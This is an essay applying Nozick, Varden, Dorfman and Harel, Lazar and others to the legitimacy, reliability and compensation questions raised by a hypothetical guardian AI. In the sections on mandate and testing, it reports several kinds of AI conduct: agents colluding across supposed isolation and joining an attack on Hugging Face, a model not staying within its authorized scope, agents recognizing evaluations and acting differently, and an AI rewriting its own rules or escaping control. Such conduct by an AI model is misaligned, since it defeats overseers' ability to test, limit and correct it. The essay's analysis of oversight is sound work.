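If all 50 independents signed up with the island's agency, most consent theorists would have little left to object to. Some philosophers who follow Immanuel Kant would still object, because they think only a public body, acting in everyone's name, may decide and enforce what people owe one another. On their view, a private firm can't gain that authority by judging well or signing up more customers.

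Lockeans usually treat public and private enforcers as interchangeable and ask only which does the job better. The legal scholar Alexander Volokh (2026) defends this approach in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* against two recent books that reject it. If the books are right, even a guardian AI that never made a mistake could lack the right to do its job.

### The agency as one side's representative

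Varden (2009), in *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist*, argues that Nozick's agency remains a private person, though an artificial one. Every step in his account is a transaction between two parties, such as a client and a firm, whereas Locke's social contract joins all its members at once. The agency acts only for its clients, so when the woman with the missing boat accuses one of them, it represents him while also deciding how she must prove his guilt and whether she has proved it.

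Varden thinks that compensation can't repair this, because Nozick faces a dilemma. If the agency bans all private enforcement against its clients, a careful independent loses her right to enforce because other independents are careless. Her compensation is permission to use the agency's court, which is what the agency already wanted. If the agency bans only unreliable methods, it owes no compensation, because nobody has a right to use those methods, and so Nozick's argument doesn't reach a minimal state.

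The dilemma seems slightly oversimplified, because Nozick could put many independents' methods in Mack's middle category, where the agency may stop people from using a method if it compensates them. But this wouldn't answer Varden's complaint that the accused man's own representative decides which methods belong there.

She also thinks the trouble starts as soon as anyone hires a protector. Suppose the woman was alone on the beach when she saw the client row her boat away. She knows who took it, but once the thief has an agency, she has to convince people who weren't there, and her word may not be enough. The thief has made her case harder by appointing someone to speak for him. Yet if accused people could not appoint anyone, an innocent man with a lying accuser would be just as helpless.

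Varden concludes that no private person can settle such cases rightfully. Nozick admits that honest people will favour different procedures. The woman may think one eyewitness is enough while the agency asks for two, and Locke's moral law doesn't settle which is right. Whichever rule prevails, one person must live by another's choice, which Lockean freedom was supposed to rule out. Varden's solution, which she takes from Kant, is a public authority whose decisions belong to everyone and to nobody in particular. Because people can't respect one another's freedom without it, nobody wrongs an islander by making her join and help pay for it without her consent. The authority could still be a minimal state, because it would enforce only the rights individuals have.

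Even if an AI proved that the client found the boat adrift, someone would still have to decide how long a boat must drift before the finder may keep it. But parliaments also have to pick one of several reasonable answers, and the people who are outvoted must live with it. So Varden needs to explain what makes a parliament's choice everyone's choice.

### Acting in everyone's name

The legal scholars Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel offer such an account in *Reclaiming the Public*, one of the two books that Volokh reviews. On their view, an official acts in the citizens' name when he defers to their outlook so closely that they bear some responsibility for what he does. He can do this without elections or their actual consent. When a contractor relies on his own judgment, the decisions are his, even if he does an excellent job for the public.

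Deferring to the public is hard when a job leaves much to judgment, since an official can't consult citizens on every decision. So Dorfman and Harel also say that an official must belong to a body of officials who work out together what the public interest requires, and that this body must stay open to direction from politicians.

Some defenders of the public-authority view think that some goods exist only if officials provide them. Their main example is punishment, because it expresses a community's condemnation, and a private person who locks up a thief can't condemn him on the community's behalf. The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli points out that this won't persuade anyone who thinks punishment is for reforming offenders or giving them what they deserve.

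Wars of self-defence are also public on this view, but Dorfman and Harel make an exception for wars with aims that don't depend on any state, such as humanitarian intervention. Anyone may fight those, and perhaps must. This exception would cover much of what a guardian AI is for. It could stop a genocide without any public standing, though on their view it could not punish the killers. (Whether a machine can punish at all is a separate question.)

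In their book chapter *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, Dorfman and Harel (2024) argue that decisions made by AI algorithms can't count as public, because public decisions must be transparent and citizens must be able to take part in them and challenge them. They say that algorithms often fail these conditions for structural reasons, which they don't expect better technology to remove. Their argument would be harder to apply to an algorithm whose rules citizens wrote and whose verdicts citizens could overturn.

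Dorfman and Harel (2015) also argue, in *Against Privatization as Such*, that widespread privatization erodes shared responsibility and political engagement among citizens. A guardian AI might erode both more than any contractor would. Citizens whose country could neither start a war nor need to stop one would have little reason to argue about when force is right, though most would probably accept that in exchange for peace.

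Cordelli argues in *The Privatized State* that a government that hands its functions to private bodies moves back toward the state of nature. She says people's rights then depend on the "merely unilateral will of private actors", a phrase Maffettone quotes from the book in a piece of the same title. Cordelli understands freedom as people's independence from one another, which is more than being left alone, so even a considerate contractor makes you less free by deciding what your rights are.

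Cordelli's argument applies to who would build a guardian AI as well as to what it would do. If governments hired a company to build it, the company's engineers might in practice decide what counts as an invasion. Replying to critics, Cordelli adds that a political system must enable citizens to assert their worth against the people in power, which a dictatorship does not do. A guardian AI would seem to fail this test too if nobody could stand up to it, even if it always treated people well.

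### Lazar on what, how and who

Seth Lazar reaches similar conclusions from democratic values. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he says that any power some people have over others is in tension with liberty, equality and a community's control of its own affairs. To answer these objections, the powerful must use their power for good ends, in the proper way, and with the right to do so, and a good record meets only the first of these requirements.

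*Automatic Authorities*, a later chapter by Lazar (2024), considers when an AI system has power itself and is more than a tool of its owners. A system very likely has such power if it can substantially affect people, could act otherwise, and is not under anyone's effective control. A guardian AI that escaped its makers' control would meet this description, and its makers could no longer answer the objections on its behalf.

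Lazar also requires publicity, meaning that reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether those who govern them do so legitimately. He imagines a town that uses a secret computer system to pick 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. One of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. The constable can't show that anyone appointed him, so Lazar thinks that you have no reason to obey and that the town has failed to give the constable any authority.

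Publicity requires that citizens know which rules the system applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated like cases alike, whether a tiny change in the data would have reversed the decision, and who authorized it. It doesn't require anyone to explain the inner workings of a neural network. Lazar's example of failure is Robodebt, an Australian system that sent thousands of people notices to repay welfare benefits. It calculated their debts by averaging their income, a rule it should not have applied, and the errors fell hardest on people who could least afford them.

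Most patients would choose a drug that works over one that doctors can explain, but Lazar argues that people can test drugs in trials, have good reason to trust their doctors, and share an interest with them in getting well. A guardian AI would have trouble meeting these conditions. Nobody can run a randomized trial of preventing nuclear war, and a decade without nuclear war might be due to the guardian or to luck.

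A guardian might also need to keep secrets, since publishing how it detects engineered viruses would help people hide them. Lazar says that an army in this position should explain itself to the public's representatives in a secure setting. That is reasonable for one country, but it would be harder to apply to a guardian that covered every country.

Lazar allows that a good enough end can outweigh these objections when every other way to achieve it is at least as objectionable. So he could accept a guardian AI in an emergency and still call it illegitimate.

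### The libertarian reply

Volokh doubts that anyone can act in another person's name in the way Dorfman and Harel require. If a friend tries hard to buy you the present you would have chosen, the choice is still his. A population is even harder to represent, because its members want different things. Volokh concludes that governments can act for people but never in their name.

Volokh also finds many public bodies that don't fit the theory. Jurors apply their own views, and a politician who tried to guide them would be committing a crime. Independent election commissions exist to keep politicians out, yet Dorfman and Harel accept them because the community chose to insulate them. Volokh sees nothing to stop this exception from leaving the rule with no effect. Ordinary people may also use force in some cases, such as to repel an attacker or make a citizen's arrest, and private guards usually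 rely on the same rights.

Dorfman and Harel concede that a private firm's employees could count as public officials if the firm gave up its own purposes and deferred to the state in everything to do with the job, though they call this case fantastic. Volokh replies that a government could write such terms into a contract, and that American courts already give inmates of private prisons the same constitutional rights as other inmates. He thinks their real objection is to certain ways of running an organization, whoever owns it.

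*Must States Do It Themselves?* goes further and defends the view that a state that consistently fails to protect people's rights has reason to hand powers, including policing, to someone better placed to protect them. Supporters of a guardian AI could use this argument, but its conclusion is that the state should delegate, not that a capable outsider may take over.

Libertarians can also object that if a public authority has only the rights its members had, calling it "public" adds nothing that 1,000 contracts could not supply. Varden's best answer is that nobody had the right to settle reasonable disagreements for everyone else, so nobody could have given that right to an agency by contract. A libertarian will ask how states got the right, since so many began by conquest and can't have got it from their origins. But if a conqueror's regime can become public by changing how it governs, a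 protective agency can presumably do the same.

### What the island's AI would need

If the islanders wanted the agency's AI to hear the case of the missing boat as a public authority, an assembly in which all 1,000 residents had equal standing would have to appoint it and define its task. Signing up the last 50 residents would not be enough, because the owners could still sell the AI or change its instructions.

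The AI would also need to publish rules, before any dispute arises, on how many witnesses a claimant needs and when a finder may keep a boat. It would have to apply them to clients and independents alike, and the islanders would need a record of who approved each rule. This is the easiest change, but alone it does little to make the AI's power public, since a private shop can publish its rules too.

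The woman would need a way to see the evidence against her claim and to appeal to judges who could overrule the AI. The appeal would be worth having only if the AI's makers had built it to obey the judges and the islanders could verify this.

Finally, the residents would need to be able to vote to change the rules and dismiss the AI. But clients outnumber independents 19 to 1 and could vote to give clients' testimony more weight in court. The AI would then be one side's representative again. To prevent this, the islanders could require more than an ordinary majority to change the equal rules of evidence. Dorfman and Harel would allow this, since they think constitutions should be much harder to amend than other laws.

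They might still object that the AI works without a body of officials. The islanders could appoint officials from among themselves to write the rules and decide doubtful cases, and leave the AI to gather evidence and carry out decisions. This would work for a stolen boat, but a missile in flight would leave no time to consult anyone. For such cases, the officials would have to decide beforehand when the AI may act, and review its actions afterwards.

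The power to dismiss the AI is itself dangerous, because whoever captured the assembly would control a force that nobody could resist. To guard against this, the islanders could require 900 votes for any change. The 950 clients could still dismiss the AI on their own, while the independents would need 850 clients to join them. A higher threshold would protect the independents better but make a bad guardian harder to remove.

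No assembly gives everyone on Earth a seat, so by Varden's reasoning a guardian AI set up by treaty would represent only the signatories, even while it protected everyone else.

A libertarian could accept all these changes on the island, since the agency could write them into its contracts. The libertarian and Varden would still disagree about the 50, because Varden says that nobody may live in the territory and refuse to join or to pay for the courts. If the woman got her boat back after a fair hearing and then declined to join, Varden would let the authority bill her, while the libertarian would let her refuse to pay.

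## Who decides which enforcement procedures are reliable

Varden and the libertarian disagree about whether the woman must pay for the court, but both assume she got a fair hearing first. On Nozick's island, the agency decides which hearings are fair. It may stop anyone from punishing its clients by a procedure that it finds unreliable or knows too little about.

### The rule on unfamiliar procedures

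Nozick puts some limits on this power. The agency may not require people to get a procedure approved before they use it, because it has only the rights its clients gave it, and no client has the right to require such approval. If each person could punish anyone who used a procedure he hadn't approved, a thief could refuse to approve any procedure and then punish whoever punished him.

Each person has a right to see enough information to tell that a procedure is reliable and fair, or at least no worse than others in use. Until he gets it, he may resist. If he then finds the procedure sound, he may not punish people for using it, though he may still resist its verdict if he is innocent. So the woman can try a client for theft without the agency's permission, but she needs to show how she will conduct the trial.

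In practice the difference is small. The agency will publish a list of the procedures it accepts, and Nozick says "it would take a brave soul indeed" to use one that isn't on it. He also expects the agency to tend to reject other people's procedures, even ones that match its own. He thinks clients will press it to keep the list up to date. But clients want protection from bad procedures and have little reason to hurry the approval of good ones, so an agency that wanted to keep out rivals could delay reviewing their procedures.

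If the client did take the boat, it is also unclear what he is defending himself against when he resists an unreliable trial. "Too high a probability of a punishment he deserves?" Nozick asks. He answers with a principle about knowledge that applies even if the guilty have no right to a reliable trial. If you know that punishing someone would violate his rights unless he is guilty, you may not punish him until you have found out whether he is, from the best position you could feasibly be in. Someone who plays Russian roulette on a stranger does wrong even if the gun doesn't fire, and so does someone who punishes a thief on a guess that happens to be right.

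There are three separate questions here: whether a procedure is reliable, whether the agency has good grounds for its opinion of the procedure, and who can review that opinion. An independent's procedure may be sound even though the agency, having seen it go wrong twice, reasonably distrusts it. Or the agency may distrust a bad procedure out of prejudice and be right by luck. Nozick addresses reliability and grounds, since he asks people to consider the matter conscientiously before they resist, but he provides no way to review the agency's opinion. The agency acts "by its own lights", and nobody else is strong enough to act on a different opinion.

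Nozick might reply that review has to end somewhere. Two groups who distrust each other's courts may also distrust every procedure for choosing between them, and he points out that a state is not guaranteed to settle such doubts any better. That is true, so we should expect some disputes to have no neutral judge, but it gives the agency no reason to refuse a judge whom both sides would accept.

### What the error rates mean

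Suppose the independents set up a panel of neighbours to try people accused of theft. The panel convicts 95 percent of the guilty and 5 percent of the innocent, and 10 percent of the accused are guilty. Out of 1,000 accused people, 100 are guilty and the panel convicts 95 of them. It also convicts 45 of the 900 innocent people. So about 32 percent of the 140 people it convicts are innocent.

Suppose the agency has an AI that convicts 99 percent of the guilty and 1 percent of the innocent. If it tried 100 guilty people and 900 innocent people, it would convict 99 of the guilty and 9 of the innocent, so about 8 percent of those convicted would be innocent.

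These shares depend heavily on how many of the accused are guilty. If half were guilty, only 5 percent of the panel's convicts would be innocent. An agency could therefore make a rival court look unreliable by sending it weak cases.

It is also hard to say how to weigh freeing the guilty against punishing the innocent. Nozick discusses maxims that say it is better for some number of guilty people to go free than for some number of innocent people to be punished. The panel frees 5 guilty people and convicts 45 innocent ones. The AI frees 1 and convicts 9, which is the same ratio with a fifth as many mistakes. Nozick also observes that a lottery that punishes only one convict in ten would make any court safer for the innocent. With this lottery, the panel would punish between four and five innocent people on average, about half as many as the AI. But it would let some 90 guilty people off,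 and 32 percent of those it punished would still be innocent.

Nozick suggests that each person would want the safeguards that minimize the total harm he can expect from crime and mistaken punishment. An islander who owns three boats may worry more about theft, while one whose neighbours dislike him may worry more about being wrongly convicted. An AI might measure a court's error rates perfectly and still not know how much risk of wrongful punishment people ought to accept.

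A flagged person is much less likely to be guilty when a guardian AI searches the whole population for rare offenders. Suppose one person in a million is making a lethal virus, and the guardian screens all 8 billion people with a test that catches 99 percent of virus makers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 7,920 of the 8,000 virus makers along with 80 million innocent people, so only about one in 10,000 flagged people would be guilty. For half of them to be guilty, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million. At a 1 percent false alarm rate, a flag might justify a closer look, but it could hardly justify forcing entry into someone's home.

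### A judge more accurate than any person

An agency that must tolerate procedures about as reliable as its own has to tolerate fewer of them once it has an AI. If the agency's court convicts 4 percent of innocent defendants and the independents' panel convicts 5 percent, the two are close enough that the agency must tolerate the panel. If the AI then cuts the agency's rate to 1 percent, an innocent client is five times as likely to be convicted by the panel as by the agency's court, and the agency has a case for banning the panel, even though the panel is as reliable as before. A still better AI might justify a ban on every human court.

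Nozick's principle about knowledge leads to the same conclusion more directly. If an AI judges guilt far better than people do, and anyone can consult it, then people who rely on their own judgment are not in the best feasible position to know who is guilty. Under the principle, nobody could punish anyone unless the AI had judged them guilty.

A client on trial could fairly object to a court with a 5 percent risk of wrongful conviction when the island has one with a 1 percent risk, even if the first court was good enough last year. This is a good argument for letting him choose the better court, but it doesn't entitle the agency to impose that court on two independents who would both rather go to their neighbours.

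All of this assumes that the AI is as accurate as its owners claim. Suppose the panel checks by reviewing the AI's old cases and counting every disagreement as a mistake by the AI. If the panel and the AI err independently, they will disagree in about 6 percent of cases, and the AI will be right in about 84 percent of those. The panel would still score the AI at 94 percent and conclude that it was slightly less accurate than they were. The panel could correct for their own errors if they knew how often they made them, but to know that they would need some other way to find out which decisions were right.

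Testers can partly get around this by using cases whose answers they already know, such as staged thefts. If the court tries 300 people known to be innocent and convicts none of them, the testers can be about 95 percent confident that it convicts fewer than 1 percent of innocent people. To show a rate below one in a million, they would need about 3 million such trials without a wrongful conviction.

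The trials would also be worthless if the AI behaved differently in them than in real enforcement. In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt notes that today's AI agents can often recognize an evaluation and act differently during it. He expects superintelligent agents to be able to avoid open violations of the law while breaking it in ways people can't readily detect.

Still, people can often check an answer they could not have found themselves. If the AI reports that the boat is in a cave below the client's house, someone can go and look. It is much harder to check a verdict that depends on the AI's estimate of which witness was lying.

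An AI would also repeat its mistakes. Fifty panels of neighbours have different prejudices, so a man whom one panel wrongly convicts may hope to persuade another. An AI that wrongly treats red sand on a hull as proof that a boat was in a certain cove will do so in every case, and an appeal to a second copy will fail too. Australia's Robodebt scheme made this kind of mistake when it applied one bad averaging rule to thousands of people. Kolt warns of a "legal monoculture", because developers are likely to build the systems that draft, interpret and enforce laws on the same few underlying models.

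This is a reason to keep the less accurate human courts. If punishment required both the AI and the panel to convict, and their mistakes were independent, an innocent person's chance of conviction would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2,000. Of the 1,000 accused, they would convict about 94 guilty people and, on average, less than one innocent person. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since a good forgery might fool both. Even if the AI's accuracy justifies stopping the neighbours from punishing people on their own verdict, the neighbours can still improve the AI's verdicts.

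### Language models on the bench

Recent experiments with AI judges mostly test how well they apply the law to given facts, which is easier than establishing the facts. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Posner and Saran varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Like law students, GPT-4o was strongly affected by precedent but not by sympathy. The professional judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran could not get the model to decide more like the judges by changing its prompt.

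The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a further experiment that Eric Posner described in an April 2026 lecture. The experiment used disputes in which a court must first work out which jurisdiction's law applies. Human judges reached inconsistent results and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes.

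Posner doesn't conclude that the models are better judges. He asked his audience whether they would want law students on the bench. Strict rule-following would suit an agency that claims only to apply a principle open to everyone, but the woman with the boat might want a judge who notices that nobody wrote the rule about abandoned boats with storms in mind. Posner also doubts, according to the University of Chicago Law School, that the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its decision. If he is right, a written opinion from an AI would do little to satisfy Nozick's requirement that a defendant be able to see that the procedure is reliable.

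Models did worse in other tests. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers had models sit the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and experienced judges marked the answers. The judges thought the models fell short of a competent human candidate, even on formulaic questions of statutory interpretation. Some answers resembled real judgments closely enough to mislead a non-expert: "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". When another language model marked the answers, its marks differed substantially from the judges', which is evidence against relying on one AI to check another.

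*Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama et al., 2025) found that models' interpretations of legal texts were unstable and matched human judgments poorly. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes a project that put more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and found that their answers to questions of legal interpretation varied over time. It also reports a warning, drawn from a paper by Google researchers, that someone could plant a false fact in models' training data for as little as $60 by buying expired web domains and filling them with misleading material. A litigant might well do this to win a case.

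These findings may not conflict with Posner's. His experiments gave the models clear governing rules, while the other studies asked for a complete judgment or for the ordinary meaning of a word, where the rules settle less. GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 model that took the Polish exam are also well behind the systems of late 2026, so their mistakes are weak evidence about a superintelligent judge. The trouble one model had grading another is more worrying, because people may have to rely more on AI graders as the systems they grade improve.

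In a large trial in Pakistan, judges given an AI assistant stayed in charge. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts into three groups. The first got the assistant and training in how to use it, the second got the assistant and only general training on technology and law, and the third got only the general training. In a district with the median share of judges from the first group, courts resolved 6.3 percent more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly. The judges mainly used the assistant to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting.

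The trial used appeals as a sign of quality, which works only because a different court can overturn the judge. If nobody could appeal against a guardian AI, there would be no such evidence about it.

### Keeping to the mandate

A reliable enforcer also does only what it has authority to do. If the island's AI judged every theft correctly but also opened people's letters, the islanders would have good reason not to trust it.

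In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In August, METR, an organization that tests AI systems, published a brief independent investigation. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

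Neither case involved a guardian AI, and agents assigned to hacking tasks may be unusually prone to going beyond their task. But both cases involved very capable systems, so a system can be good at a task and still fail to stop where it ends. The Hugging Face attack also matters for proposals to have one AI make a decision, another check it and a third carry it out. Those proposals depend on the systems staying separate, and OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate with each other.

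OpenAI could respond to its test results by not releasing the model, but nobody would have that option if a guardian AI first exceeded its mandate after becoming stronger than everyone else.

### Catching every offence

An AI that judged accurately and never exceeded its mandate could still enforce too much. Police forces miss most minor offences because they have limited staff and attention. Kolt argues that AI agents working at superhuman speed and scale could make "perfect enforcement" possible for the first time, detecting and penalizing even the smallest infraction.

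He thinks perfect enforcement would probably be a change for the worse. People could no longer resist an unjust law by breaking it, and those who wanted to challenge a law in court might face a penalty before any judge had heard them. It would also give enormous power to whoever controlled the AI agents, such as the companies that built them or an authoritarian government. If people lost control of the agents, the agents themselves might decide how to enforce the law.

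Accuracy only measures how closely verdicts follow the rules, so a flawless court makes bad rules more harmful. If the island's rules treated anyone who untied a boat from another person's mooring as a thief, a sensible guard would still let the woman fetch her own boat, but a perfect enforcer would convict her every time.

On the other hand, a guard who looks away for the woman may also look away for his cousin, and patchy enforcement tends to fall on people the guards dislike. An agency that caught every thief could also deter theft with milder penalties. So Kolt's objection is strongest against an enforcer with a long list of offences. It has little force against stopping massacres and engineered plagues, because protest requires neither.

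But an AI that could find every virus maker would also see a great deal else, and its developers could later add to the list of prohibited acts without building anything new. Forethought responds to this danger by demanding strong guarantees that its guardians would enforce only a narrow code.

### Tests, standards and an outside court

The agency could answer doubts about its AI by letting outside testers, neither chosen nor paid by the agency, examine it. They could mix staged cases into the ordinary caseload so that the AI couldn't easily tell them apart, and give it opportunities to exceed its mandate. They could also change things that shouldn't affect the verdict. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) sets up such a test with 20 model configurations as judges and stronger and weaker models as advocates. On the island, a skilled advocate and a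 clumsy one could argue the same theft on the same evidence. If the verdict changed, the advocates' skill would be influencing the court.

Tests can measure error rates, but the islanders would still have to decide which rates are acceptable. The agency should therefore publish its limit and let independents argue for a different one. A published limit would also partly answer Rothbard's objection that once people may ban whatever frightens them, the bans have no end. The agency would have to follow the limit too. If it forbade any procedure that convicted more than 2 percent of innocent people, and testers found that its AI convicted 3 percent of innocent independents, the agency would have to stop using the AI on them.

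That is unlikely to happen if the AI sets the limit itself. Kolt points out that an AI with influence over the laws that apply to it could write its own law, for example by making the rules more lenient. He notes that Anthropic already lists several Claude models among the contributors to the document that guides Claude's behaviour. He also worries that AI systems could change rules so quickly that people wouldn't know what the law currently was. A fixed delay between announcing a new limit and applying it would help.

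If the woman and the agency disagreed about whether her procedure met the limit, they would need a court that the agency didn't control. Nozick leaves open who should bear the burden of proof. The court could put it on the agency, for instance by accepting a procedure unless the agency showed within 60 days that it was unacceptable. The judges could be useful even if they were less accurate than the AI, as long as they didn't make the same mistakes. They would sometimes block a sound decision, which would do little harm in a case about a stolen boat. If the agency suspected someone of having a dangerous virus, the court might have to let it seize the material first and hear the case the same week.

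The hardest part is getting the AI to obey the court once nobody can force it to. The islanders could test this too, by having the court issue orders at unpredictable times, including orders to release people the AI was sure were guilty, and checking whether it complied. If it failed while the agency's human guards were still stronger than the AI, the islanders could switch it off and wait for a better one. Once the AI was stronger than the guards, the islanders would no longer be able to act on a failed test.

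## What compensation would be owed to those the guardian prohibits

Even if the island's AI passes its tests and the outside court agrees that the woman with the missing boat may not punish clients by her own methods, Nozick holds that the agency may stop her only if it compensates her for it. He gives two standards for how much it owes.

### Full compensation and making up for a disadvantage

Nozick says that a payment fully compensates you for another person's act if you are no worse off with both the act and the payment than you would have been with neither. If a neighbour wrecks your fishing net and you would be just as happy with $80 as with the net, then $80 fully compensates you.

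Nozick says that he "shamelessly" ignores the general problems of working out how you would otherwise have fared. If a neighbour ruins your rotting net the day before it would have torn anyway, Nozick doesn't say whether the neighbour must pay for the net as it was or as it would have been a day later. He tentatively suggests that if you do nothing to limit the damage, the neighbour owes only what a reasonably prudent person would have lost.

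Nozick uses a weaker standard for people who are forbidden to do something risky. His example is an epileptic who might drive all his life without hurting anyone. A ban seriously disadvantages him in a society that depends on cars, so the people who want to be safe from him must help pay for his taxis. They needn't pay the full fares, because he no longer has to buy petrol, insurance and repairs. But people owe a man nothing for stopping him from playing Russian roulette on them, and a factory's neighbours owe the owner nothing for forbidding a dangerous process if he has other ways to make a profit.

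Almost everyone drives, so an epileptic barred from driving ends up worse off than people normally are, whereas a factory owner barred from using a dangerous process loses only his most profitable option. Nozick requires compensation for the first kind of loss, which he calls a disadvantage, but not for merely being worse off than before. He adds that perhaps the owner should also be compensated if the process is his only way to earn a living.

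An epileptic forbidden to drive might prefer to bargain and hold out for much more than taxi fares. Nozick replies that someone who pays you not to endanger him gets nothing that he wouldn't have had if you didn't exist. A racketeer who sells "protection" from himself offers the same kind of bargain. So a person who gives up a risky activity may claim compensation for his own loss but not a share of what others gain.

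Nozick has no worked-out theory of disadvantage, and he leaves his principle of compensation, at least initially, in "a somewhat fuzzy state". The principle may still be enough to show that the agency owes the independents something, but a guardian AI's makers would need to know how much.

### What the agency would pay

Nozick thinks the cheapest way to compensate an independent is to protect her against the agency's clients, since leaving her exposed and reimbursing her for every theft would cost more. Suppose a basic policy costs $100 a year, and she spent $60 a year on a watchman before the ban. She can put that $60 towards the policy. If she can't comfortably pay more, the agency owes her the other $40.

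This works only because she had been spending money on protection. If she had guarded her boats herself at night, the ban would save her sleep but no money. Nozick says the agency may not then give her $40 and leave her to choose between going undefended and finding paid work to raise the rest. It owes her the price of the policy, minus the money she no longer spends on protecting herself and whatever else she can comfortably afford.

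| Independent | Cash she used to spend | Further sum she can comfortably pay | Agency's contribution to a $100 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired a watchman, has nothing to spare | $60 | $0 | $40 |
| Hired a watchman, has a little to spare | $60 | $25 | $15 |
| Kept watch herself, has a little to spare | $0 | $10 | $90 |
| Hired a watchman, is rich | $60 | $40 or more | $0 |

The rich independent gets nothing, although she now pays $40 a year more than before. If the policy protects her no better than her watchman did, full compensation would give her that $40. Nozick does require full compensation in one case. If the agency delays someone's trial of a client because it doesn't know whether that person's procedure is reliable, and the procedure turns out to be reliable, the agency must fully compensate that person for the delay.

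Another independent can easily afford the policy but doesn't want it. She moved to the island to get away from police, and she wants to settle her own quarrels. Full compensation would require the agency to pay whatever would leave her as content as before, and perhaps no sum would. Nozick points out that if nobody can compensate for an injury, a rule that allows it only with compensation in effect forbids it. So full compensation could give her a veto over the agency's ban. The weaker standard takes the veto away by giving no weight to what she cares about most. It counts her as no worse placed than normal, because the other islanders don't judge their own cases either.

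Warren worried that clients would quit to claim the discount. Nozick thinks few would, because the agency helps only people who would be disadvantaged by buying a policy. A client who can afford the $100 would have to buy the policy back at full price or go without. Even a poor client who quit would lose her protection against the independents.

If each of the 50 independents got $40, and 100 hard-up clients left to claim the same, the remaining 850 clients would each pay about $7 extra a year. That probably wouldn't make all of them leave the agency. The larger difficulty is that the agency would have to find out what each independent could comfortably pay, and people would have a reason to hide it.

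Nozick also says clients could avoid the cost of compensation by buying a cheaper policy that covers theft and assault but doesn't protect them from people enforcing their own rights. These clients would owe the independents no compensation because they wouldn't be prohibiting them from doing anything. He expects almost everyone to buy the fuller policy. A guardian AI that protected everybody would not give people this choice.

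### Whether payment can make the ban rightful

In 1977 the legal scholar Randy Barnett objected that compensation can't justify violating a right, because only the person who holds a right can give it up. In his view, paying the woman would settle a debt to her but wouldn't make it permissible to stop her. Robert Paul Wolff argued in the same year that Nozick's strong view of rights should lead him to forbid every boundary crossing the victim hasn't agreed to, whatever the payment. People would then be unable to do anything for fear of trespassing, so Nozick compromises, and Wolff argued that he has only intuition to decide how far to compromise and how much compensation to require. Warren quotes both objections and is broadly sympathetic to them.

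Nozick had already considered a similar dilemma, that you needn't pay compensation if you have a right to forbid something, and shouldn't forbid it if you don't. He answers that your right to forbid it may be conditional on paying compensation. On this view, the woman never had an unconditional right to punish people by a dangerous method, so a compensated ban doesn't violate her rights. Mack told Warren that Barnett begs the question by assuming that the ban is a violation. Warren agrees that Barnett's objection misreads Nozick, but thinks this may clear Nozick "only on a technicality". He suspects that requiring compensation is a tacit admission that something morally questionable has happened.

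Nozick has the better argument here. Someone who ties up at a stranger's dock to survive a storm should pay for the planks he breaks, even though he did nothing wrong by tying up. Barnett's rule also gives a bad result for the epileptic. Either he may drive despite the danger, or his driving counts as a kind of attack and he has to pay for his own taxis. It is fairer to forbid him to drive and help him pay for the taxis.

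But Nozick's defence works only if the forbidden method is too dangerous. If the woman's procedure is as reliable as the agency's, she has a right to use it, and Barnett is correct that no payment makes it permissible to stop her. A guardian that banned safe activities along with dangerous ones could not justify the bans on the safe ones by paying compensation.

The critics also have a stronger case about the amount. Barnett accuses Nozick of assuming a "just price" that no market has set. But this objection also applies to Barnett's own view that victims should get compensation, since somebody has to estimate that without a market too. The more serious problem is that Nozick's agency chooses the ban, the amount and the form of payment. Childs joked that Nozick generously offers the people he restrains "nothing less than the State". An outside court could set the amount instead.

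The agency could be required to pay compensation before a ban took effect. Nozick expects a ban to fail if it harms others more than it makes its beneficiaries safer, because the beneficiaries won't be willing or able to pay enough. This holds only if they have to pay, and a guardian AI's makers could impose a ban without paying anyone.

### Developers who may not build

An AI company that the guardian forbids to train a very strong system is in much the same position as the factory owner. The baseline is the ordinary business of a software company, and the loss is a chance of much larger profits. If the company had a 10 percent chance of making $500 billion, full compensation would come to about $50 billion. Under Nozick's weaker standard it would get nothing, as long as its other products sold. Only people with no other way to earn a living would have a claim, perhaps to wages while they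 retrained. This seems right, since the company's neighbours shouldn't have to pay it not to endanger them.

Brazil, which wanted a strong system to run its hospitals and defend its borders, has a better claim. If no country had such a system, Brazil would be no worse off than the others, and Nozick's standard would probably give it nothing. But if the guardian's makers use the same technology to treat their own patients, Brazil is like the epileptic, forbidden something that other countries do and benefit from.

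A guardian that only stopped violence could make up for Brazil's lost border defences by protecting the country, but it couldn't help the hospitals. Its makers would therefore have to let Brazil use their medical systems or pay for something equivalent.

Nozick's discussion of insurance suggests a better remedy. Suppose people without liability insurance are forbidden to do certain risky things, such as driving. He thinks the cheapest way to compensate those who can't afford insurance would almost certainly be to provide it, which would also lift the ban on them. Likewise, the guardian's makers could give Brazil the safety testing it couldn't afford and allow the training once the system passed. This wouldn't help if nobody knew how to test such a system.

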